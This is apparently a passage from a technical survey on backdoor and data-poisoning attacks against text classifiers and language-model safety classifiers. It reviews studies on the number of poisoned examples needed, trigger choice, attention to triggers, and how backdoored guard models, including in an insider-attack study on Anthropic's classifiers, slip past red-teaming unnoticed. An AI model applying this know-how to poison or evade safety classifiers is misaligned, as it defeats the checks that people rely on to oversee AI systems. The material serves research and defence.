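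Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tested the effect of a trigger word's rarity in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*. They wanted a film-review classifier to return a negative verdict whenever a review praised a male actor in a particular way. They inserted a short sentence calling a male actor "strong" into 5 per cent of the training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. They then repeated the experiment with three synonyms of "strong" that occurred less often in the data.

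| Word in the trigger sentence | Occurrences in the data | Success with a linear classifier (%) | Success with BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,681 | 33 | 100 |
| powerful | 980 | 42 | 100 |
| capable | 433 | 91 | 100 |
| vigorous | 18 | 100 | 100 |

The linear classifier was logistic regression on vectors from Doc2Vec, which represents a whole document as one vector. This is among the closest of the tested models to a mean-pooled classifier with a linear head. With naive Bayes, the attack's success rate also rose, from 21 per cent for "powerful" to 97 per cent for the rarer "vigorous". BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, learned all four triggers perfectly, so rarity made no measurable difference to the larger models at this budget.

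The trend is convincing, but the individual percentages are imprecise. Nearly all the success rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests a test set of about 33 reviews. "Strong" and "powerful" would then differ by three reviews, and "powerful" and "capable" by sixteen.

The four words also differ in more than frequency. "Strong" and "powerful" are common terms of praise in film reviews, so the classifier probably learned from the clean data to associate them with "positive", the opposite of the attacker's target label. This correlation may explain part of the effect.

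The rest of the sentence was the same each time, and a model that uses context can learn from a combination such as "powerful actor" even if both words are common. BERT seems to have done this at least once. After training on poisoned reviews with "powerful", it also gave the attacker's label to every test review with "robust" in the same place, although the attacker had never used that word.

### Poisoned moderation data

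Gupta and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on film reviews and on forum posts labelled as hate speech or clean, which are closer to the data a moderation classifier handles. They poisoned 1 per cent of the 7,703 training posts, about 77. The BERT classifier then passed 79.1 per cent of hateful posts as clean once the attacker had altered them. Its accuracy on unaltered posts was 91.5 per cent, practically the same as without the attack. On film reviews, about 69 poisoned texts gave a success rate of 62.8 per cent.

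This is a true backdoor, since it affects any text that the attacker alters in the same way. The trigger is a collection of words that the attack works into each text, rather than a single token. To choose these words well, the attacker needed word counts for the whole training set. When the attacker could see only the texts they had contributed, the success rate fell to 63.3 per cent on hate speech and 32.3 per cent on film reviews.

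The main results include no untampered model for comparison, so the hate-speech success rates may overstate the effect of the backdoor. Two rival methods that rewrite the whole text also succeeded far more often on hate speech (55.3 and 78.3 per cent) than on film reviews (17.0 and 30.9 per cent). This may be because even a classifier with no backdoor misses many hateful posts after someone has reworded them.

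*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite harm, in which moderation blocks harmless posts about a minority group. The experiments on race use 16,672 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity collection, and those on gender use 6,883 tweets labelled for sexism. The attacker picks non-abusive texts about Black people or women, inserts a trigger word near the word that identifies the group, and changes the label to "abusive".

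The accuracy of a standard BERT-based classifier fell from 73.6 to 65.2 per cent on the comments and from 89.0 to 83.8 per cent on the tweets. Liang and colleagues also measured the gap between the groups in how often the classifier called a text abusive. For the tweets, it grew from 6.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Among texts that really were abusive, it grew from 11.5 to 19.5 points. The attack had a larger effect on a classifier trained to treat the groups equally, at least on the comments, where the gap across all texts rose from 1.1 to 10.3 points.

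The attack is built like a trigger backdoor, but the results do not show that it works as one. Liang and colleagues report no attack success rate, and accuracy fell by five to eight points, whereas a backdoored classifier should behave normally when the trigger is absent. Flipping the labels of many harmless posts about women could teach a classifier to treat such posts as abusive regardless of the inserted word. Separating the effect of the flipped labels from that of the trigger would require flipping the same labels without inserting the trigger, or running the same test posts with and without it. Rare tokens did more damage than altered spellings of the group's name, which suggests that the inserted word matters to some extent.

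The size of the effect is also uncertain. A second comparison in the paper, using the same comments and the same rule for choosing texts, gives a gap of 11.2 points and an accuracy of 70.7 per cent. This pair of figures matches none of the three classifiers in the main results.

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker wants the classifier to pass particular misogynistic comments. He looks for "opponents", the researchers' term for existing training texts that push the classifier towards the wrong answer on one of those comments, and adds copies or paraphrases of these texts to the training set.

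The linear classifier with frozen embeddings shows why this can work. Let $x$ be the pooled vector of a training text labelled "safe" and $x'$ that of the comment the attacker wants to get through. One training step on the first text changes the logit of the second by

$$\Delta z' = -\eta\,p\,(x \cdot x' + 1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "unsafe" that the classifier gives the training text, and the 1 comes from the change in the bias. A "safe" text whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the comment's therefore lowers the comment's score the most, especially if the classifier is still unsure about that text.

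Enneifer and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets and found that a small fraction of malicious inputs may be enough to change the verdict on a chosen comment. Performance on other texts hardly changed, and the attack also worked on other models. In NIST's terms, this is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, so a defender has no trigger to find.

### Wrong labels, right labels and what readers notice

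Dai and Chen's attacker labelled negative reviews "positive", so anyone who reread them could see that the labels were wrong. An attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to texts whose correct label is the one he wants the trigger to produce. In moderation, these are harmless messages labelled "safe". He may have to use this method if he can submit texts but someone else labels them.

The trigger's z-score is the same whether the poisoned texts are harmful ones mislabelled "safe" or harmless ones correctly labelled "safe", because it depends only on counts of words and labels. But each gradient descent update strengthens the trigger in proportion to $p$, the probability of "unsafe" that the classifier currently gives the text. For a harmful text with a logit of 2, $p$ is 0.88, and for a harmless one with a logit of −2, it is 0.12, so the mislabelled text strengthens the trigger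 about seven times as much per update. This may be one reason why Gupta and colleagues' success rate on film reviews rose only from 62.8 to 66.2 per cent with five times as much poisoned data.

Correct labels don't help the attacker if the text itself looks odd. Gupta and colleagues note that inserting a fixed word or sentence brings success close to its maximum but is easy to notice. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), You and Lowd measured both how well attacks work and how easily people notice the poisoned texts. They poisoned 5 per cent of 6,920 film-review sentences, using only texts that already had the attacker's label or should have had it after rewriting, and trained RoBERTa on the result. Seven students then looked at pages of twenty texts, half of them poisoned, and picked out those that seemed suspicious.

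| Kind of poisoned text | Attack success rate (%) | Poisoned texts that readers missed (%) | Texts whose label readers agreed with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence inserted | 95.7 | 22 | 69 |
| Rewritten with an unusual sentence structure | 80.6 | 38 | 18 |
| Rewritten in biblical style | 99.6 | 36 | 87 |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9 | 94 | 100 |

The plain paraphrase was almost impossible to notice, but it had almost no effect because it gave the classifier little to distinguish the poisoned texts from the others. Some less visible poisons still work.

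The last column shows that examples described as "correctly labelled" can have wrong labels. Readers agreed with 93 per cent of the labels on the original sentences. But rewriting sentences to fit an unusual structure often destroyed their meaning, and inserting a sentence at random sometimes obscured it. Some of the success of those two attacks may therefore come from wrong labels.

The detection rates probably overstate what ordinary checking would catch. The readers knew to look for poisoned texts and had practised on examples, and half the texts they saw were poisoned. An annotator who expects none and sees one in twenty would presumably miss a larger share. Each rate is also based on only twenty texts per method.

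### Why the budgets do not line up

The next table collects the budgets. Where a study tried several, it shows one that illustrates the result.

| Study | Training data | Poisoned texts | Labels | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Cumming | Mail stream with 3,417 spam messages | 341,700 | Correct | None | 101 spam messages pass |
| Guillion and Graham-Cumming | One user's mail | 3 | Correct | Three common words | One legitimate email blocked |
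| Dai and Chen | 10,000 reviews | 100 (1%) | Wrong | 15-word sentence | 95% success |
| Gupta and colleagues | 7,703 forum posts | About 77 (1%) | Correct | Many words | 79% success |
| Yavuz and Gursoy | Part of a set of 50,000 reviews | At most 2,500 (5%) | Wrong | Sentence with a rare or common word | 100% or 33% success, linear classifier |
| Liang and colleagues | About 10,000 comments | 10 to 100% of one group's harmless texts | Wrong | One word | Accuracy down, gap between groups up |
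| Enneifer and colleagues | Two datasets | A small fraction | Not altered by a trigger | None | Chosen comments pass |
| You and Lowd | 6,920 sentences | 346 (5%) | Mostly correct | Fixed sentence | 96% success |

The percentages have different denominators. Dai and Chen divide by the whole training set, while Liang and colleagues divide by the harmless texts about one group. If those texts make up a tenth of the data, poisoning half of them poisons 5 per cent of the whole. Graham-Cumming's ratio is relative to real spam and reaches 100 to 1.

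Counts of poisoned texts are no easier to compare, because one text can contain much more poison than another. In the three-message attack on POPFile, each message contained the attack's word 1,000 times. According to the earlier calculation for an averaging classifier, a text's effect also depends on its length and on how often training repeats it.

The results measure different things. An attack success rate of 95 per cent covers any negative review containing the trigger, whereas the misogyny attack succeeds or fails on one comment at a time. The figures for abusive language describe how a classifier treats a whole group. Several of the success rates are also given without the corresponding rate for an untampered model.

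In the experiments that report a success rate, the researchers varied the percentage of poisoned texts but kept the training set the same size, so the number of poisoned texts rose with the percentage. Dai and Chen's result is therefore consistent with an attacker needing either 100 texts or 1 per cent of the training set. For a platform with a million training texts, that is the difference between 100 poisoned texts and 10,000. To tell which is right, an experiment has to vary the amount of clean data separately, as researchers have since done with language models.

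## Experiments on language-model safety classifiers

A guard model, which screens the requests sent to an AI system or the system's answers, is now often a language model itself. Its developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model to read a message and output a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", and uses the probability of one label as the score. Words in such a model have no fixed scores, so we can no longer use the flip condition to work out how strong a trigger must be. But the tokens still influence each other through a kind of weighted average, and training sets the weights.

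### How a trigger draws attention to itself

The part of a transformer that does the averaging is the attention head. It computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $t$, the head compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of each token it can see and turns the results into weights (real models also divide each product by a constant):

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}$$

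The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors with these weights. If all the products are equal, this is mean pooling. If $n$ other tokens have equal products and the trigger's product is larger by $r$, the trigger gets a share $e^r/(e^r + n)$ of the weight. The next table uses $r = 5$ and the earlier message with $b = -1$ and an average token score of 3.

| Other tokens | Trigger's weight, plain mean | Trigger's weight, lead of 5 | Strength needed, plain mean | Strength needed, lead of 5 |
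|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 88% | 39 | 0 is enough |
| 200 | 0.5% | 43% | 399 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13% | 1,999 | 12.5 |

In the short message, even a trigger with a score of zero changes the verdict, because it takes nearly all the weight away from the harmful words. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor in two ways, by making the trigger's contribution more favourable or by making the head attend almost entirely to the trigger.

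A language model has many attention heads in each layer. In most current models, these heads let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A trigger at the start of a message can therefore alter the vectors of every token after it. The model produces its label at the last position, which can attend to the whole message.

### A theorem for a single head

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analysed the simplest classifier that uses attention. It has one head and computes

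$$f = \sum_{t} a_t\,(\nu \cdot x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$, $\nu$ is a linear head, and the weights $a_t$ come from comparing each token with a learned vector. This is the averaging classifier of the earlier sections, without a bias and with learned weights in place of $1/n$.

In the artificial data, some of the $n$ tokens in each text carry a signal that reveals the correct label, and the rest are noise. In a share $\varphi$ of the training examples, the attacker replaces some noise tokens with a trigger $\alpha$ times as long as the signal and switches the label. Under several assumptions, including some about how training proceeds, the classifier eventually fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. With high probability, it also makes few mistakes on new clean texts and gives the attacker's label to nearly all new texts with the trigger.

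Wang and Arora write that the trigger must be "sufficiently strong but not overly dominant". A stronger trigger lowers the maximum poisoned share that the theorem allows. Their experiments on artificial data, with one signal token and one trigger token in each text, show what happens above and below the permitted range.

| Trigger's strength relative to the signal | Poisoned share | Accuracy on clean texts | Triggered texts still classified correctly |
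|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

Only the middle row shows a backdoor in the full sense. In the last row the trigger works, but the classifier now performs so poorly that its owner would reject it.

The theorem doesn't establish whether attention lets a trigger work regardless of message length. Wang and Arora give an example of values that satisfy their conditions, but the trigger's strength in it grows in proportion to $n$, as the flip condition requires under plain averaging. Their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a weaker trigger might also work. The proof also covers only one attention head, whereas a guard model has hundreds.

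Measurements on larger models show that triggers attract a lot of attention. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) found that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrated on the trigger when the text contained it and looked normal otherwise. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) measured attention in instruction-following models, where a one-token trigger received an average weight of 0.37 in a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.48 in a poisoned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. If attention were spread equally over a 100-token text, the trigger would receive 0.01. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers affect only certain attention heads, which then show very similar patterns across texts.

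In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, disabling about 3 per cent of attention heads was enough to reduce the attack success rate by more than 90 per cent. This is better evidence that those heads cause the backdoor behaviour than their attention weights are, because a head can have a high weight without causing the behaviour.

### Count or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned texts separately from their share of the training data. The experiments on small classifiers had varied the two together. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models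 on half and twice that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers tested a harmless backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They could measure this behaviour during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

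In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to moderation, because the trigger had to override a judgement about harm. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A curve they fitted to these results implies that the number needed for an 80 per cent success rate rises from about 30 to 34 over that range. They warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the curve is a poor guide to much larger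 datasets. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, which again ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes models agree to a request, for which 20 to 50 poisoned examples were enough. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a harder behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly calls a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90 per cent success, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and their share of the data had no consistent effect.

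*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that the figure of 250 documents may not apply to other behaviours. Its experiments added poisoned documents to the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, to plant a backdoor that would affect the model's actions as an agent. One run used 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. That was ten times the number of documents that had sufficed for gibberish, yet the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Using 50,000 documents gave no better result. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

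A backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching model on examples that taught it to answer in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They did not test the different kind of training that turns a base model into a guard model, so their pretraining results don't show that 250 documents on the web could plant a backdoor in a moderation classifier. An attacker with access to the classifier's own fine-tuning data faces fewer obstacles.

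### A prompt-injection filter

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of a small safety classifier trained to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to make an AI system obey their author instead of its own instructions. Lelle fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. People often publish adapters for others to download.

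The training data consisted of 546 clean examples. Lelle added injections that began with the trigger, a citation of a particular internet standard, and labelled them benign. He kept all the clean examples and varied only the number of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned examples added | Runs | Triggered injections labelled benign (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | 96.6 |
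| 15 | 3 | 31.1 | 94.5 |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1 | 95.4 |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9 | 96.8 |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| 25 | 1 | 100 | 95.7 |

The backdoor appeared as the number of poisoned examples rose by about ten, and it could not be detected from clean accuracy. In the middle of that range, the outcome depended a good deal on chance. At 22 poisoned examples, the success rate had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across the three runs. The test set contained only 60 injections, so each one changes the success rate by 1.7 points, which is small compared with the differences between runs.

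Lelle then replaced the trigger with other phrases and tested them on a classifier trained with 50 poisoned examples. Citations of other standards in the same series worked 96 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time without the section number used in the training phrase. Citations with the same structure from other standards bodies worked only 17 per cent of the time. The classifier had evidently learned to respond to little more than the series' abbreviation. This unplanned result is the closest in these experiments to a single token overriding the rest of a message.

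It is hard to predict which token a model will rely on. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same kind of data relied instead on the ordinary preposition at the start of the phrase. When Lelle used a different trigger, a phrase of common words claiming official permission, the Qwen classifier responded to a combination of words rather than any single token, and 25 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 79 per cent.

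In Lelle's tests, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples on larger models. A Qwen classifier with 7 billion parameters let through 58 per cent of triggered injections after 5 poisoned examples, and the attack reached its full effect by 15. Halving the number of weights in the adapter reduced the attack's success rate with 25 examples from 100 to 53 per cent on the smaller Qwen model.

Lelle's results complicate the account based on attention. To locate the backdoor, he replaced selected internal values while the classifier processed triggered texts. Replacing values in the middle and later MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately, reduced the trigger's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. Replacing the value vectors used by attention made no meaningful difference. This need not conflict with the experiments that disabled whole attention heads, because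 attention could carry information about the trigger to the position that produces the label, and the MLP blocks there could turn it into a verdict. That explanation is a guess, since the studies used different models and interventions.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most direct test on a moderation system comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies the type of classifier that Anthropic designed to stop people from talking its models into giving dangerous help. A written "constitution" states which content the system prohibits, and a language model can use it to generate harmful and harmless training examples. The attacker in the study is a person or AI system inside the company who can change this training data and wants to bypass the classifier later with a secret trigger.

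For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to recognise requests for help with biological harm. They used about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 training examples and added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones, which were harmful requests containing the trigger and labelled "harmless". They trained each combination three times, choosing the examples to poison at random each time. They set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of about 5,000 harmless questions, many of them on biology or medicine.

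At every training-set size, about 32 poisoned examples were enough to get nearly all harmful requests with the trigger past the classifier, both in a set that resembled the training data and in a set of adversarial requests. Those 32 examples are 0.4 per cent of the smallest training set, which has 8,000 examples, and 0.1 per cent of the largest, which has 33,000. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, and 32 examples had been only just enough for the smallest set, the largest would have required about 130. The sizes span only a fourfold range, so this is weaker evidence for a constant number than the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range, but it comes from a classifier used only to judge harm.

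Bowers and colleagues repeated the attack on an internal classifier that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and is built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 harmful requests containing the trigger passed, and with 128 all 100 did. The test requests came from a different source than the training data. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Lelle's results show how much runs can differ when a backdoor is only partly established, so a second run with 32 examples could have given a much higher or lower figure than 67. The training data also differed from those for Qwen3 in ways that could affect the number of poisoned examples needed, so the results don't show that the internal model was harder to poison.

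#### The cost in robustness

Before using such a classifier, a company would normally have red-teamers test it by trying to get harmful requests past it. They don't know the trigger, so they would find the backdoor only by luck or through a side effect. Bowers and colleagues therefore measured whether the backdoored Qwen3 classifiers had become easier to fool without the trigger.

Backdoored and untampered classifiers showed no clear pattern of difference on plain harmful requests or on adversarial ones in their original form. But the backdoored classifiers missed more requests when the researchers wrapped them in prompt injections that gave the classifier some reason to let them pass. The trigger in this study was a phrase of several words that reads like an instruction not to flag the message, so the classifiers had apparently learned to be more lenient towards similar texts too. The researchers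 also found that an attacker could often keep this loss of robustness small. On the internal classifier, neither poisoned version did much worse than the clean one on the company's own sets of easier and harder attacks.

Those results come from fixed collections of attacks. Real red-teamers refine attacks that nearly work, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers might have noticed a weakness that the collections missed. Nobody in the experiment reviewed the training data, by hand or automatically. A reviewer who reads 300 random examples out of 33,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing any of 32 poisoned ones, but a program that checks every label would cover all 32. The study therefore shows that the attack works once poisoned examples are in the training set, but not how often an insider could get them there. The researchers suggest that companies restrict access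 to the data as a precaution.

The experiments tested only two base models. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) includes safety misclassification among the attacks planted in its roughly 800 backdoored models, but its purpose is to compare defences.

### Where the averaging classifier is still a guide

The constant number agrees with the derivation for trained embeddings, where the amount of clean data mattered mainly if weight decay had time to take effect. Fine-tuning a language model is usually too short for that. With Lelle's settings, weight decay could shrink the added weights by at most 0.04 per cent over a run.

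The derivation also explains why clean examples can help the attacker. They keep ordinary words associated with the correct labels, so the classifier learns to associate the wrong labels with the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, observed a similar effect in language models and in an image classifier. A small set of poisoned examples did not produce a backdoor on its own, but it produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In a simplified model, the clean examples resolved an ambiguity about which feature of the poisoned texts mattered. *SilentCall* also reports that the harmless data kept the backdoor from acting when the trigger was absent.

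Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor in a language model. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning on Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The weights that respond to the trigger also help process other text, so training on clean data changes them. This effect has no counterpart in the averaging classifier, where further training would not change the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in the clean texts.

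The learning rate has a weaker effect than the derivation predicts. In the averaging classifier with a fixed $w$, the number of updates needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a rate 16 times lower would require 16 times as many poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate rose by a factor of 4.5, from 20 to 90.

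The researchers also found that poisoned examples are less effective when many of them share a batch. Under plain gradient descent, ten poisoned examples in one batch change the model about ten times as much as one does, so grouping them should make little difference. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. One possible reason is that language-model training methods adjust the size of each step, so ten times the gradient doesn't produce ten times the change.

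The derivation also doesn't explain the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that models of very different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents, and Lelle's larger classifier needed fewer examples than his smaller one. An averaging classifier with longer embeddings needs fewer updates only if its weight vector $w$ is also longer, and the length of $w$ doesn't measure a model's ability to learn from few examples.

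Above all, a language model has already learned what words mean before anyone poisons it, whereas the trigger in the earlier calculation started with a score of zero and got all of its strength from training. Bowers and colleagues deliberately chose a phrase whose meaning suggests that a message should not be flagged, so their 32 examples may have strengthened a tendency that the model already had. A nonsense phrase, which they did not test, might have needed more examples. Lelle's comparison of two triggers points the other way, since the phrase that claimed official permission worked less well than the citation. But his classifier was trained to detect prompt injections, and such a classifier learns to treat a claim of official permission as a sign of an attack. Training the same biological-harm classifier once with a meaningless token and once with a meaningful phrase would show how much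 of the effect comes from the meaning.

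## What released and deployed systems show

In all of these experiments, someone planted the trigger on purpose, but ordinary training can also give a token more influence than its meaning justifies. Researchers have found hundreds of such tokens in text-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for search engines and classifiers to use.

### Tokens that pull sentences towards a fixed similarity

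In 2024, a discussion on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, drew attention to a Romanian word that, when added to a sentence, made the embedding model Sentence-T5 rate that sentence as more similar to an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues then looked for such words, which they call sticky tokens, in 40 published models.

Embedding models compare two sentences by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Chen and colleagues found that a sticky token doesn't simply raise the similarity. It pulls it towards a fixed value $u$, the average similarity between tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is about 0.8 for the base version of Sentence-T5. By their definition, a token $t$ is sticky if

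$$\left|\,\text{Sim}(s_1,\; s_2 + n \text{ copies of } t) - u\,\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, whether the copies go at the start, at the end or at random places. The researchers set $n$ to 8 and chose a separate tolerance $\varepsilon$ for each model.

In a model that averages fixed embeddings, repeating any token often enough would have a similar effect, because the pooled vector would approach that token's embedding and the sentence's original meaning would fade. Sticky tokens are unusual because eight copies are enough and very different sentences end up near the same similarity.

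Nobody can test every token on every pair of sentences, so the detection program narrows the search. It keeps only sentence pairs with a similarity below $u$ and discards tokens that no ordinary text can produce. It tries each remaining token on five pairs, scores how consistently the token raises the similarity, and shortlists the top 2 per cent. It then checks those tokens against the definition on all the pairs it kept. Because those pairs all have similarities below $u$, this check can confirm that a token raises low similarities, but not that it lowers high ones.

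The program found 868 sticky tokens, between 2 and 103 per model and never more than about 0.14 per cent of a vocabulary. A token found in several models is counted once for each, so one end-of-text marker accounts for 12 of the 868. Control markers make up 64 of the total, and 191 tokens contain characters outside the English alphabet, often fragments of Russian or other words. Some of the rest are everyday English words. Larger models didn't consistently have more or fewer sticky tokens. The tolerance ranged from 0.025 to 0.209, so a model with a high count may have had a looser test.

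Chen and colleagues measured the damage by adding tokens equal to 10 per cent of each text's length and comparing the effect of sticky tokens with that of random ones. The table shows some of the scores for Sentence-T5, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Original text | Random tokens added | Sticky tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching scientific claims (SciFact) | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Searching medical texts (NFCorpus) | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
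| Classifying emotions | 51.34 | 51.30 | 50.20 |
| Classifying users' intentions | 69.70 | 66.57 | 66.83 |

Sticky tokens badly degraded search but hardly affected classification, which is closer to moderation. In the published results for eleven models on three classification tasks, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 3.6 points and random tokens by 2.7. Random tokens did at least as much harm in 13 of the 33 combinations. Sticky tokens did far more damage in some cases, such as the emotion task for E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 48.4 to 40.2 with sticky tokens and to 46.9 with random ones. A search engine ranks texts by similarity, so it fails when many similarities become nearly equal. A classifier may tolerate the same shift if texts of different classes stay on different sides of its boundary.

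Chen and colleagues also examined attention in Sentence-T5, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Attention weights above 0.4 from other tokens were much more common for sticky tokens than for normal ones. The difference was moderate in the first six layers and largest in the last ones. Attention in backdoored models similarly concentrates on the trigger, but this analysis covers a single model and doesn't establish that attention causes the stickiness.

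There is no evidence that anyone planted these sticky tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect they result from thin training data for some languages and rarely used vocabulary entries. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of inserting a single token. Ten per cent of a ten-token sentence is one token, but the results don't separate short texts from long ones. None of the tasks involved moderation. A sticky token moves many texts towards one region of the embedding space, and whether a moderation classifier labels that region "safe" or "unsafe" depends on its linear head. This could be tested by adding a model's sticky tokens to harmful and harmless messages and counting the changed verdicts.

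### Names of groups that count as evidence of abuse

Moderation has an older example of words with undeserved influence. If the name of a minority group appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, training raises its score, even though the word is harmless. Suppose the name scores 6 and all other words score zero. With the bias of −1 from the earlier examples, a three-word sentence containing the name gets a logit of 1 and is classified as "unsafe", while a twenty-word sentence gets −0.7 and passes. The classifier would be most likely to block short posts in which people say who they are.

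*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on this bias. A 2019 study found that hate-speech classifiers reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled the data. Later work showed that they misjudge slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed, and that they perform worst on texts by the communities they are supposed to protect. One remedy is to train classifiers to treat groups equally, but Liang and colleagues' poisoning experiment undid much of that effect. Another is to use language models, which take context into account and could in principle tell an insult from a self-description.

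Stranisci and colleagues tested whether newer systems still have the problem. They ran sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through four training-data filters and three guard models with 8 billion parameters each. The table compares how often five of these systems flagged sentences that mention transgender people with how often they flagged sentences that mention cisgender people.

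| System | Cisgender mentions flagged (%) | Transgender mentions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual vocabulary | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The three guard models come from organisations on three continents and define harm differently, yet all of them flagged transgender mentions at least about one and a half times as often. The overall rates are high because this comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged.

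The comparison doesn't prove that the identity word caused the verdicts. Sentences that mention transgender people also contained terms from the sexual-vocabulary list more often, and those terms may have caused the verdicts. The problem is even clearer for mentions of Central Americans. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 per cent of them and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent, but 99.3 per cent of the same sentences contained a term from the list. Isolating the word's effect would require comparing sentences that are identical except for the group's name.

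Many of the verdicts were probably wrong, whatever caused them. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of the ones a guard model had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate on ordinary text.

### Where averaging is still in use

One of the four filters in that audit closely resembles the simple classifier. It is a fastText model trained on the Jigsaw toxicity comments. The developers of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, released it with their recipe. It flagged only 8.1 per cent of the Central American sentences, far fewer than any of the guard models did. A trigger in such a filter could keep toxic pages in a training corpus or remove harmless ones, and no user would see the filter's verdict.

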